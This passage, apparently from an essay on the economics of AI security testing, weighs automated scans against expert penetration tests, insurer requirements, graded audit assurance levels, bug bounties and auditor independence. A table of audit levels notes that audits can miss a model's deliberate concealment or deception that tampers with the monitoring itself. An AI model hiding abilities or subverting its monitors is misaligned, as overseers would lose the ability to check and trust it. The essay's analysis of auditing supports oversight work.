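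Synack, another seller of human testing, reports something closer to a change in behaviour. It writes in *The New Standard* that it increasingly sees customers of fully autonomous tools begin to hire human testers. The hopeful view predicts this, but Synack gives no number, and companies happy with their automated tools would have had little reason to contact it.

None of this evidence separates the two effects. Budgets can rise because companies have more AI to protect, even if each application gets less expert attention than before. To measure displacement, researchers would need records of the expert tests companies bought before and after they started scanning, and the same records for similar companies that didn't scan. Sellers could start by publishing how many of their scan customers also hire experts. Microsoft's early scan was available in only four cloud regions, so researchers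 might have been able to compare customers inside and outside them, although anyone could have used a free tool instead.

### Reports that state their depth

The people who ask for tests have more influence than they may realise. Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 security practitioners in June for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), and 49.4% said they tested AI systems only when a stakeholder specifically asked. In Pentera's survey, 44% of firms said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing on their AI systems. If insurers accept any report as proof, the scan is worth 28 to the large firm and the expert 10. Insurers could change the firm's choice by accepting a scan report only for low-risk uses.

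To do that, they need to be able to tell reports apart. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that make the most capable models:

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of a model, from outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
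| 2 | Months | Logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas that nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Any system or decision, including the inner workings of models | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, by design |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable immediately, expected the second within months, and thought the top two still needed new technology. A bank's chatbot doesn't need a multi-year audit, and a default scan would fall below the first level. But the last column would be useful on any report. A scan could be graded as a test of known attacks on standard categories of harm, with a warning that it didn't cover the bank's own rules.

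A graded report could also include what Kaur calls the test's "evidential ceiling", the most that one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. If suppliers had to print how little a clean 40-goal scan can show about uncommon failures, they would find it harder to charge expert-test prices for it.

Grading has an advantage over requiring expert tests from everyone. If the small firm needed an expert test to launch, it would have to accept a loss of 30 or give up its chatbot. If its scan instead received a low grade, the report would be worth less to the firm, but the firm would still have a reason to scan.

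### Payment for findings

A buyer who can't judge how hard a tester worked can pay for what the tester finds. Microsoft does this with bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws in its products. It paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The year before, it paid $17 million.

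A flat reward would have the same fault as a bonus for test scores, because finders would collect easy flaws and ignore hard ones. AI worsens the problem because it makes shallow flaws easier to find. Microsoft's programme received far more AI-driven reports in the second half of the year. Programmes usually respond by paying according to severity. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* describes a contest that added 50% to the reward for high-severity flaws. The largest single reward in the year to June was $200,000.

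Bounties suit large companies better than small ones. Someone has to check each report, and in the Pentest-Tools.com survey only 20.3% of practitioners had a process for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. The average payment per researcher at Microsoft also fell from about $49,000 to $36,000 as more people took part, so the best researchers may look for better-paid work. A bounty programme that receives few reports is weak evidence of security, since skilled people may not have tried. A small company could instead hire an expert for a fixed number of days and add a bonus for any serious flaw that the scan missed.

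### Testers who don't depend on the result

Bounties reward people for finding flaws, but customers may also want a trustworthy statement that a tester looked hard and found none. To provide one, the tester must be able to report flaws without losing the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company has to pay. The auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under similar rules, though the experiment also included checks on their work.

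Government institutes can provide some of this independence. In May, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced new agreements with the American and British institutes that test AI. Microsoft and the American institute will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. Shared tests would make it harder for a seller to choose attacks that suit its own product, although Microsoft will help write these tests. The institutes concentrate on advanced models and national security, so they won't test something like a shop's chatbot.

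For ordinary applications, insurers may be the best candidates to pay for expert testing. An insurer that covered the deep losses of both the large firm and its customers would expect to pay out 90 if the firm only scanned. If the insurer paid the extra 48 for an expert test, it would still save 42, as long as the firm repaired the flaws and didn't take its safer chatbot to a cheaper insurer the following year.
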